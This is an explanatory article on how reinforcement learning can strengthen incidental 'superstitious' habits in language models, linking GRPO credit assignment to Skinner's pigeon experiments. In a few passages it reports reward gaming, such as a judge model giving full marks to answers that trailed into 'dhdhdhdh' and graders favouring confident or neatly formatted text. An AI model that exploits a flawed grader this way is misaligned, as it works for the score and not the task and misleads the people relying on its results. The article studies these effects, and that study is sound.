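# Superstitious behaviours from incidental reinforcement in language model training

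## How reinforcement learning assigns credit to a language model's answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and making it more likely to repeat those that scored well. AI companies apply it to language models that can already produce fluent text, to make their answers more accurate or more to users' liking. The score usually covers a whole answer, which can run to thousands of words, so it applies to everything in the answer, including the step that solved the problem, the opening pleasantry, the bulleted list and the model's favourite metaphor. Training may therefore strengthen habits that did not contribute to the score. Such habits are called "superstitious", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons. How far this happens in language models is an open question, and it is hard to answer because a habit that looks useless can also grow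 for other reasons, such as the grader giving it extra marks.

### Tokens, rollouts and rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a program draws one, appends it and repeats. Reinforcement learning calls the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each conditional on what came before:

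$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, and a rollout is one complete answer the model generates during training. Training can reward only behaviour that appears in a rollout, so the results depend heavily on the base model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tried to train several models to produce a particular line from a film, rewarding them only when the full line appeared. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for near misses can overcome this problem, but under an all-or-nothing score a habit has to occur in some of the model's answers before training can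 strengthen it.

The reward is the number that a grader gives a rollout. In some training runs the grader is a reward model, a second model that developers train on judgments of which of two answers to the same question is better. In others the grader is an automatic check, and its result is called a verifiable reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward for a maths problem as 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The working has no effect on a reward of this kind. A reward model scores the whole text, so tone and layout can affect the score.

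### From one score to a change in every token

Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, where the average runs over prompts and over the answers the model samples. The slope of this quantity with respect to the parameters is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

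The update takes an answer the model has just produced, finds the small parameter change that would make each token more likely, adds these changes up, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. The sum over tokens appears because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The trouble with credit arises because $R$ stands outside the sum, so the same reward scales every token's change. Treating every token as a separate action with its own score gives an identical formula if the only reward arrives at the end, as Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*.

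With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula makes right answers more likely and makes no update for wrong ones. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the model's expected reward on that prompt, and call the remainder the advantage. This reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard proof that the average does not change. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by a constant baseline.

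An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

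$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and if all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because each answer is measured only against the others in its group, developers often sample many more answers per prompt than with other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, and training on them raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

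The full GRPO objective adds two restraints. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. GRPO adds up the contributions within each answer, divides the sum by the answer's length in tokens, and then averages over the $G$ answers in the group.

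*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping to remove the incentive for an update to move the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a right answer that started at a probability of 0.10 brings no further gain once it passes 0.12. Because the limit is on a ratio, tokens that are already likely have room for larger absolute increases. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, when the ratio is still 1. DeepSeek made only one update per set of samples, but many later training runs make several.

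The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek used $\beta = 0.04$, and some later runs leave the penalty out. Unlike the advantage, the penalty varies from token to token, but it carries no information about which tokens helped.

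### Four answers to one problem

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model samples four answers.

| Answer | Working | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds 340 and 68, gives 408 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Writes 17 × 4 = 58, corrects it to 68, gives 408 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Writes 17 × 4 = 58, adds it to 340, gives 398 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Multiplies by 42 by mistake, gives 714 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some programs divide by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87 but makes no important difference.) Every token in answer B gets +1, including both the false "58" and its correction. In answer C, the correct step 17 × 20 = 340 gets −1, as does the slip. Mishra and colleagues state as a theorem that when the only reward comes at the end, every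 token in an answer gets the same credit, so filler gets as much as the decisive step.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticised how reinforcement learning assigns credit in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined a hundred attempts at a maths problem, three of which reach the right answer. Training then raises the probability of every token in those three, including the tokens in any mistaken steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work yields a single number, which the algorithm spreads over the entire attempt. He said a person who had solved the problem would instead go back over it and ask which parts had gone well. He called reinforcement learning "terrible", but still better than the pure imitation of human text that came before it.

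GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes Karpathy's example more extreme. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a right answer equals $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the group. If three answers out of a hundred are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 5.7 and each wrong one about −0.18. GRPO applies the same large advantage to every token of a rare correct answer, whether the model guessed it or reasoned its way to it.

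Karpathy's objection to scoring each step, the obvious remedy, is that nobody has a dependable automatic way to give partial credit, and that a language model acting as judge breaks down under sustained training. In one run he described, the rewards suddenly became perfect because the judge gave full marks to solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Jang adds that helpfulness, or whether code passes its tests, is often a property of the whole answer. Researchers have kept looking for ways to assign credit more finely, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of work from January 2024 to July 2026, counts 56 core methods.

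### Why much of the misplaced credit cancels

Karpathy's picture dwells on the right answers, but the wrong ones push too. Write $\psi_i$ for the sum of the token gradients in answer $i$, the direction that would make the whole answer more likely. If a fraction $p$ of the group is right, and one sets aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, a little algebra turns the GRPO update into

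$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(\bar\psi_{\text{right}} - \bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the right and the wrong answers. Whatever the two averages have in common drops out. If all four answers to 17 × 24 open with "Let's work this out", that phrase gets +1, +1, −1 and −1 in exactly the same context, and its probability gets no net push. The slip "58" occurs once in a right answer and once in a wrong one, so it roughly cancels as well. The correction in answer B has no counterpart among the wrong answers and gains. More generally, a token that is equally common in right and wrong answers gets pushed both ways, and on average the pushes cancel, though a finite sample need not balance.

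Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, illustrated the importance of the baseline in a May 2026 interview with Patel about the Go program AlphaGo. In his example, two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 of them because of a single better move. If training copies the winner, it reinforces that move along with nearly 30,000 others that provide no useful signal. An ideal baseline would give all of those other moves a weight of zero. GRPO's group mean is far cruder because it measures only how often the model succeeds on the prompt and contains no information about individual moves.

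Whether real training runs behave as the algebra suggests is something one can measure. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, recorded how the probability of every token changed in single GRPO steps on maths problems. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their own answer's advantage: tokens in right answers became less likely, and tokens in wrong answers more likely. When the experimenters trained on right answers alone, most of this flipping disappeared, so it must come from right and wrong answers acting on each other. To first order, the log-probability of token $j$ changes by

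$$\frac{\eta}{N}\,\big(A_1\, g_1 \cdot g_j + A_2\, g_2 \cdot g_j + \dots + A_N\, g_N \cdot g_j\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch, $A_k$ the advantage that token $k$ has from its answer and $g_k$ the gradient of that token. Each token feels its own advantage plus a spillover from every other token whose gradient points the same way. In practice the spillover is large mainly between two occurrences of the same token, both of which the model had considered fairly unlikely. When Cheng and colleagues took such matching tokens out of an update, the change showed that they had been raising the probability of their counterpart in about 75% of cases, against 50% for tokens picked at random.

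In the same experiments, training on right answers alone mostly boosted template and formatting tokens, as Karpathy's description would predict. Adding wrong answers shifted the gains towards words that carry the reasoning. The team also estimated the value of individual tokens by letting the model finish the answer many times with and without them. The tokens that GRPO boosted were more valuable on average than the ones it suppressed. This is good evidence that a single score per answer can partly separate useful tokens from useless ones. However, the evidence comes from three Qwen models trained on maths with right-or-wrong rewards, and many useless tokens could still have been boosted despite the higher average. The effect also shrank with fewer samples, and it faded or even reversed when nearly all answers were right or nearly all were wrong.

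Ordinary engineering choices can weaken it too. Many training programs split a batch at random into smaller ones, so the right and wrong answers to one prompt end up in different updates. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, keeping them together raised the average score over six maths benchmarks from 37.8% to 42.3%. Balancing right and wrong answers in each update as well raised it to 45.0%. The gain for a newer 4-billion-parameter model was much smaller, from 49.1% to 50.8%.

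*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, goes further and argues that reinforcement learning's sparse feedback is an advantage. Imitation learning gives feedback on every token, but most of it concerns incidental detail. The one bit that reinforcement learning supplies concerns only success, which would explain why models improve so much in so few steps. This argument is sound for the average update, provided the reward measures what its designers wanted, though the post acknowledges that individual updates may be very noisy.

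Even the average update, however, does not distinguish a phrase that produces right answers from one that merely tends to appear in them. The part that remains after the cancellation is, in Cheng and colleagues' terms, the covariance between the advantage and the presence of a token, and both kinds of phrase have a positive covariance with reward.

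## What superstition means, from Skinner's pigeons to language models

Psychologists faced the same ambiguity decades earlier, when they tried to tell whether an animal's act had produced its reward or merely preceded it. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* describes an experiment on eight hungry pigeons, reduced to 75% of their normal weight. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

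Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting each occurrence. One bird turned anticlockwise about the cage, making two or three turns between food deliveries. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these habits had been noticeable before the food began to arrive.

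One of Skinner's pigeons got food only once a minute. It first made a sharp movement of its head to the left, which grew over many hours into a hopping step from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit had nearly disappeared. This fading of a learned behaviour after reward stops is called extinction. The hop returned when regular feeding resumed. After a second extinction, regular feeding produced a different habit, walking about the cage, and the hop never reappeared.

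### Skinner's argument

Skinner said the birds behaved as if their actions caused the food to come, and he compared them with card players who have rituals for changing their luck. His explanation has four steps:

1. A reward strengthens whatever behaviour it closely follows. Closeness in time is enough, and the behaviour need not have produced the reward.
2. A hungry bird is always doing something, so food that arrives by the clock always follows some act.
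3. That act therefore becomes more frequent, although only accident put it there.
4. A more frequent act is more likely to be under way when the next food arrives, which strengthens it again.

An accidental habit can form and sustain itself if the next food comes before the habit has faded. Skinner found that giving food every 15 seconds was far more effective than giving it every minute because the habit had less time to fade, though an established habit could survive intervals of two minutes.

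Other experimenters could test several predictions of this argument. Habits should differ from bird to bird, because the accidental pairings of act and food differ. The act that most often coincides with food should become more common than the others. A habit the bird has already learned should have an early advantage when food stops depending on behaviour, because it will coincide with food more often than any other act.

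### What later experimenters saw

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure in *The "Superstition" Experiment* and kept closer records. They gave four pigeons food either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, while an observer noted which of 16 kinds of behaviour each bird showed and when.

Once the birds' behaviour had stabilised, it fell into two classes. Interim activities, such as turning and wing flapping, came soon after a meal, when no more food was due. They varied a good deal between birds, as Skinner's account requires, but they rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. The terminal response began later in the interval and usually continued until the food arrived. In all four birds it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

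The way the pecking arose is even harder for Skinner's account to explain. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening. No other act coincided with food so often, so by his account it should have grown stronger. Instead it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in the earlier ones. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that food naturally makes pigeons peck, and that the time since the last meal had become a signal for food, much as a bell did for Pavlov's dogs. They acknowledged that this did not explain every case.

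Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, mostly with four pigeons each and food every 15 seconds. The pigeons pecked little, but nearly all of them did the same few things. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then came back and stepped, bobbed and bumped their breasts along the wall that held it. This pattern appeared within two days in the first experiment.

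Several of the experiments tested Skinner's account. Two birds had just learned to peck for food and two to turn in circles. When the food began to arrive on a timer, all four lost the trained habit and took up the common pattern. In another group, 12 sessions without food extinguished the common pattern, and it returned when the food did, whereas Skinner's bird had switched to a new habit. Making food depend on staying near the wall did not reliably increase that behaviour. When untrained birds had food withheld for approaching the wall, the behaviour still emerged, though it later declined in three of the four birds. When the experimenters moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain.

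Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner's explanation was wrong and that frequent food elicits feeding behaviour typical of the species. They still gave reward a smaller role, because earlier training changed the mix of movements. They suggested that Skinner may have watched his birds mainly at the start, when behaviour varies more, and recorded single movements where a fuller record would have shown a shared pattern.

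Some evidence supports Skinner. Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, rewarded only untrained pigeons' first three pecks at a key, then gave them food whatever they did. The birds kept pecking the key for about 50 sessions. But a light that comes on before food can draw pecks by itself. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, object that Neuringer's experiment and others like it did not properly control for this. They add that in many such studies pecking fell, often almost to zero, once food no longer depended on it.

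Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, questioned whether the later experiments replicated Skinner's, because they focused on settled behaviour. Skinner wrote, in a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration. Accidental reinforcement may therefore play some part in what a pigeon does early on, but it has lost most of its support as an explanation of the behaviour pigeons settle into.

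### Contiguity and contingency

The weak point is the first step of the argument. Contiguity means that a behaviour and a reward occur close together. Contingency means that the reward is more likely, or less likely, when the behaviour occurs than when it does not:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behaviour}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no behaviour})$$

If a rat gets water in 5% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never at other times, $\Delta P$ is 0.05. If it also gets free water in 5% of the seconds without a press, $\Delta P$ falls to zero. The contiguity has not changed, because water follows a press as often as before. In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) trained 57 rats in this way, setting the probability of water separately for seconds with and without a press.

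The free water would make no difference if contiguity were enough. APS Observer's *Predictable Peckers*, a letter criticising Skinner's explanation, cites Hammond's work among numerous experiments showing that animals do not respond reliably when the reward is equally likely whether or not they respond. Therapists apply this when they give a person attention or food on a timer, whatever the person does, to reduce problem behaviour such as self-injury. If accidental pairings built habits easily, the treatment should often backfire, but Ingvarsson and Fernandez found few signs of that in the research they reviewed. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the treatment strongly reduced the problem behaviour.

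Skinner partly anticipated the objection. He conceded in his paper that a pigeon's behaviour 15 seconds after a meal comes from a fairly limited set, so a clock that delivers food at that moment in effect favours the behaviours in that set. The birds were therefore not entirely free of contingency, even though no single act brought the food.

Accidental habits seem to occur in people, but not reliably. In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) put 20 students in a booth with three levers and a counter. Points arrived at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds, with a red lamp and a buzzer, regardless of what the students did. Three students developed persistent superstitious behaviour, while most did nothing consistent. One of the three gave a lever a few short pulls and then long ones, another touched many things in the booth, and the third showed a bias in responding that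 Ono called sensory superstition. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that people in such studies can make up rules about what earns a point, so a habit like this may come more from a mistaken theory than from the reward's direct effect.

### Five explanations for a habit in a trained model

In Hammond's experiment the lever press itself changed the chance of water, so contingency and causation went together. In a language model's training, reward can be contingent on a habit that doesn't cause it, such as using a phrase that merely tends to appear in right answers. Deciding whether a language model's habit is superstitious therefore requires asking both whether reward is higher on average when the habit is present and whether the habit causes the increase.

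| Explanation | Is reward higher on average when the habit is present? | Does the habit raise the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance reinforcement | No, only in the answers that happened to come up | No |
| Hitchhiking | Yes | No |
| Unintended reward | Yes | Yes, against the designers' wishes |
| Update bias | Not necessarily | No |
| Real usefulness | Yes | Yes, by improving the answer |

**Chance reinforcement** occurs when an incidental behaviour grows through luck in which answers the model sampled or the grader rewarded. The reward does not depend on the behaviour, but in a small batch the two can coincide more often than they would on average. Schulz (2026) created such a case on purpose in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on batches of eight plays of a game in which the answer was a pair of letters, each A or B. Schulz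 wrote the answers in advance and, for one copy of the model, rewarded two plays per batch, chosen without regard to their answers. Every update made the two rewarded answers more likely and the other six less likely. Because the rewarded answers varied from one update to the next, the updates did not consistently favour any answer. Whether such updates can still add up to a lasting habit depends on their size and the size of the batches.

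**Hitchhiking** occurs when an incidental behaviour becomes more common because it is correlated with something that causes reward. The clearest case is a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026). Each possible answer had a hidden quality that alone determined its chance of reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect their reward. GRPO made the trait spread when it was more common among the better answers and decline when it was more common among the worse ones.

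*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a related effect in agents that could call a search tool. When an irrelevant cue in the prompt matched the type of task in at least 80% of the training examples, the cue came to trigger searches on maths problems. At 70% or below, the effect largely disappeared. *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963) describes a parallel in people, who kept pressing a button that never produced a reward because a rewarded press on another button often followed.

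Soubki and colleagues use "superstition" more broadly, for any trait that changes through this kind of selection without being an explicit target of the reward. The difference matters in their main experiment, where they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong hint in later tests. The example they print has four options, so a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing. Following hints could therefore earn reward directly, and the habit probably contributed to the model's success rather than just accompanying it.

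**Unintended reward** occurs when a grader gives a higher score to a behaviour its designers did not want to reward. Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" is an extreme case, since the string raised the judge's score despite being worthless to a reader. In everyday training, the flaw may be that the grader scores confident or neatly formatted text slightly higher.

**Update bias** is a tendency of the training formula to favour a behaviour regardless of the reward. The GRPO objective, for instance, divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one only −0.001, so training discourages the tokens of long mistakes less than those of short ones. Among right answers, the same division reinforces the tokens of short answers more strongly.

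**Real usefulness** means that the habit helps the model produce better answers, even if it looks pointless. In the 17 × 24 example, rechecking caught a slip in answer B and changed the result from 398 to 408, though a reader might regard the habit as a tic.

One habit can have several of these causes. For example, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to bulleted lists, while lists also tend to appear in more carefully organised answers. Lists would then become more common through both unintended reward and hitchhiking.

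### Which habits deserve the name

In everyday usage, a superstition is a belief. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* defines it as a belief formed from a false conception of causation. A habit alone is not evidence of belief in a pigeon or a language model, so it is safer to define superstition by behaviour. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, treats the issue as a question of how well an animal can recognise a causal relation between an action and its consequence, and whether coincidence can fool it.

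By that standard, chance reinforcement is superstition in Skinner's sense, because coincidence alone strengthens the behaviour. Hitchhiking is superstition in a looser sense. The habit grows because of a reward it did not help produce, but the correlation behind it is real and can persist however much data the model trains on. Unintended reward does not qualify, because the behaviour does produce the score and the mistake is in the grader. Update bias does not qualify either, because the formula itself drives the change and no coincidence with reward is necessary. Useful habits are also not superstitions, because they are skills.

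How to remove a habit depends on its cause. Larger samples reduce the effect of luck, but they would make a flaw in the grader show up more reliably.

### Where the comparison with pigeons holds and fails

Trained models resemble Skinner's pigeons partly because reinforcement learning drew on research into animal learning. Richard Sutton, who founded modern reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, had studied psychology and used the literature about animals. He told Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, that their method was "basically instrumental learning", which means learning from the consequences of one's actions.

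The comparison between pigeons and language models works best for the repertoire a learner starts with. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed separating the origin of behaviour from the way reward selects among existing behaviours, as biologists separate variation from natural selection. A pigeon's repertoire is largely innate, while a language model acquires most of its own in pretraining. The rule that training can reward only what a model already does also held in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), where small models first learned a puzzle from 9 million recorded games.

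A shared habit may also reflect the learners' starting repertoire. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe experiments in which ring-necked doves on a food timer behaved much like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor. The same kind of schedule produced "superstitions" that were similar within a species but could differ between species. If many training runs from one base model all develop the same odd phrase, luck is likewise an unlikely explanation, because it should favour different phrases in different runs. Starting habits, a shared grader or the training formula are more likely causes.

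Food, however, also makes a hungry pigeon peck, and the bird can come to expect it. In ordinary training, the reward never appears in the text the model reads, so the reward for the current answer cannot bring out a pretrained habit, though a prompt can. Ordinary training therefore has no direct counterpart to the feeding behaviour that Timberlake and Lucas observed.

In Skinner's account, food mainly strengthens whatever the pigeon is doing when the food arrives, but the credit GRPO gives a token does not depend on how close the token is to the end of the answer.

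The largest difference comes from the baseline, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. An exact copy of Skinner's procedure would reward every answer regardless of content, and the model would learn nothing from these equal rewards, however often a phrase coincided with them. If every answer then scored zero, a habit would not necessarily fade as the pigeon's hop did, because the rewards would still be equal.

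Chance reinforcement therefore requires rewards that differ between answers for reasons unrelated to the habit. But even then, Skinner's fourth step does not apply to language models. Random rewards strengthen and weaken a habit equally on average, however common it becomes. A lucky run can still make the habit somewhat more common, but this growth does not make further growth more likely than decline.

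Schulz came close to testing this in another experiment, which used a design from animal research called yoking. In a yoked design, two subjects receive the same rewards but only one controls them. Schulz used two copies of a model that had already learned to answer B and then A. One copy received a reward with probability 0.9 for that answer and 0.1 for any other. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. The update compared the reward for each play with the average reward for the other seven in its batch.

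Over eight such pairs, the copies in control gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and their twins in 634. The twins mostly switched to answering A twice, which avoided a 0.2 penalty that Schulz gave every copy for opening with B. This penalty was the only consequence that still depended on the twins' answers. On Skinner's account, the rewards should have kept the old habit going, since they arrived in roughly nine plays out of ten. The penalty makes it impossible to tell what the unrelated rewards would have done alone. But in this small game, a minor penalty that depended on the answers had more effect than a large amount of reward that merely coincided with the habit.

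## Behaviours that grow by chance

A group of four answers can show how chance reinforcement works. Two are right and have an advantage of +1 each, and two are wrong and have an advantage of −1 each. Two of the four also contain a tic, such as a stock phrase, that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The tic is equally likely to appear in any of the six possible pairs of answers.

| Where the two tics fall | Probability | Sum of their advantages |
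|---|---|---|
| Both in right answers | 1/6 | +2 |
| One in a right answer, one in a wrong answer | 2/3 | 0 |
| Both in wrong answers | 1/6 | −2 |

The average push is zero, but one group in three still moves the tic, half the time up and half the time down.

A general argument gives the same result. For each option open to it, a model computes a number called a logit, and raising an option's logit raises its probability. Suppose one logit controls the tic, which appears with probability $p$, and let $h$ be 1 in an answer with the tic and 0 in an answer without it. An answer with advantage $A$ then pushes the logit by an amount proportional to $A(h-p)$. If the tic and the advantage are independent, the average push is

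$$\mathbb{E}[A(h-p)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[h-p] = 0$$

because $p$ is the average of $h$.

That average covers all the samples the model might have drawn, but each update uses only one. The pushes in a single run add up like the steps of a random walk. Over 100 groups like the one above, the total has a standard deviation of about 11.5, which corresponds to about six more lucky groups than unlucky ones, or the reverse. The reward does not then return the tic to its earlier frequency, because the average push is also zero at the new one.

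### Batch size, learning rate and baseline

Larger batches shrink the drift. With eight answers, four of them right and four containing the tic, the chance that all the tics land in right answers is only 1 in 70. If each update averages over $G$ answers with advantages scaled as in GRPO, and the learning rate is $\eta$, then luck moves the tic's logit over $T$ updates by about

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{T\,p(1-p)}{G}}$$

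as long as $p$ has not changed much. Four times as many answers per update halve the drift. Doubling the learning rate doubles the drift from each update. But useful learning also goes twice as fast, so a developer who stops at the same level of progress sees the drift grow by a factor of only about 1.4.

One can compare luck with a real correlation. Let $\delta$ be the difference in average advantage between answers with the tic and answers without it. The correlation then moves the logit by $\eta\,T\,p(1-p)\,\delta$, which grows with $T$, while luck grows only with its square root. The two are equal when

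$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $N = TG$ is the total number of answers in the run. The DeepSeek run that introduced GRPO had about 9.2 million. For a tic in a tenth of the answers, $\delta$ comes to about 0.001. If half the answers are right, that is a difference in success rate of about 0.05 percentage points. In an experiment with 1,000 answers, the same calculation gives about 5 percentage points.

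In a large run, then, a correlation too small for anyone to notice can have more effect than chance. The calculation assumes that one logit controls the tic on every prompt. If the model uses a phrase in only one kind of conversation, far fewer answers push its probability up or down, so chance matters more.

Without a baseline, a constant reward reinforces whatever the model happens to sample. Suppose that every answer earns a reward of 1 and that a tic with a probability of one half appears in three answers out of four. Three answers push the model towards the tic and one pushes it away, so the tic becomes more likely although it earned nothing extra. It would have become less likely if it had appeared in only one answer out of four, so the average push is still zero. A baseline of 1 removes the push entirely.

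Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this tendency to repeat whatever was tried "committal" behaviour. They simulated a choice between an option that always paid 1 and one that always paid 0. The baseline was −1, so both options had positive advantages and training reinforced whichever one the learner drew. They ran the simulation 100 times at each of three learning rates. The learner settled on the option that paid 0 in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, with the highest figure at the highest learning rate.

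These runs used the natural gradient, which in this problem divides each update by the probability of the option drawn, so rare choices cause large jumps. Chung and colleagues proved a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what GRPO uses. In a related three-option problem, they found that setting the baseline to the expected reward kept the learner from getting stuck. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this baseline can guarantee that the natural gradient finds the best option.

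GRPO's group mean approximates this baseline, which protects against the cruder kind of commitment but not a subtler one. Suppose a model has finished a correct solution and is choosing how to sign off. Every sign-off it samples has a positive advantage, so training reinforces whichever one came up. After a wrong solution, training suppresses whichever one came up. If the model chooses its sign-off the same way in both situations, these updates tend to cancel. If it has learned to treat the situations differently, its choice of sign-off drifts separately in each.

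### How a small lead grows

A different effect appears when two behaviours earn the same reward and a third earns less. Let behaviour $i$ have logit $z_i$, reward $r_i$ and probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The average reward is $\bar R = \sum_j p_j r_j$, and its slope with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage. The factor $p_i$ appears because the model samples common behaviours more often than rare ones, so they receive more updates.

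Suppose three behaviours have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.3, so their logits change by 0.14, 0.07 and −0.21 times the learning rate. Both good behaviours gain, but the more common one gains more, even though they earn the same reward.

Geodesic, an AI safety research group, gave a short proof in July 2026 that this lead keeps growing when training follows the average update in very small steps. The logarithm of the ratio between the two good behaviours changes at the rate

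$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (p_1 - p_2)(r - \bar R)$$

where $r$ is the reward they share. Both brackets are positive as long as behaviour 1 is ahead and some worse behaviour remains.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, that the difference between $e^{-z_2}$ and $e^{-z_1}$ is constant if the two behaviours earn the same reward. The pushes on the logits also always sum to zero, as 0.14, 0.07 and −0.21 do. Together these two facts determine the whole path in the example.

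| Bad behaviour | Commoner good behaviour | Rarer good behaviour | Ratio of the good behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 to 1 |

Barzdukas and colleagues left open whether the lead grows without limit, but in this example it does. The bad behaviour's logit keeps falling. Because the logits have a fixed sum, at least one good behaviour's logit must keep rising, and the constant difference caps the logit of the rarer good behaviour. The growth slows, however, because the advantages shrink as the bad behaviour disappears.

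The update formula favours the more common of two equally good behaviours, so this growth is a form of update bias and does not depend on chance. When the two start out equally common, chance determines which one gets ahead.

The effect also depends on the type of update. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that under the natural gradient the factor $p_i$ disappears, so both good behaviours grow by the same proportion and their ratio stays at 2 to 1.

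Whether a habit grows this way also depends on how the model represents it. If the model samples a tic separately from the solution, the average push on the tic stays zero however common the tic is, as in the earlier calculation. The rich-get-richer effect applies to complete alternatives that compete with one another, such as solving a problem in code or in prose.
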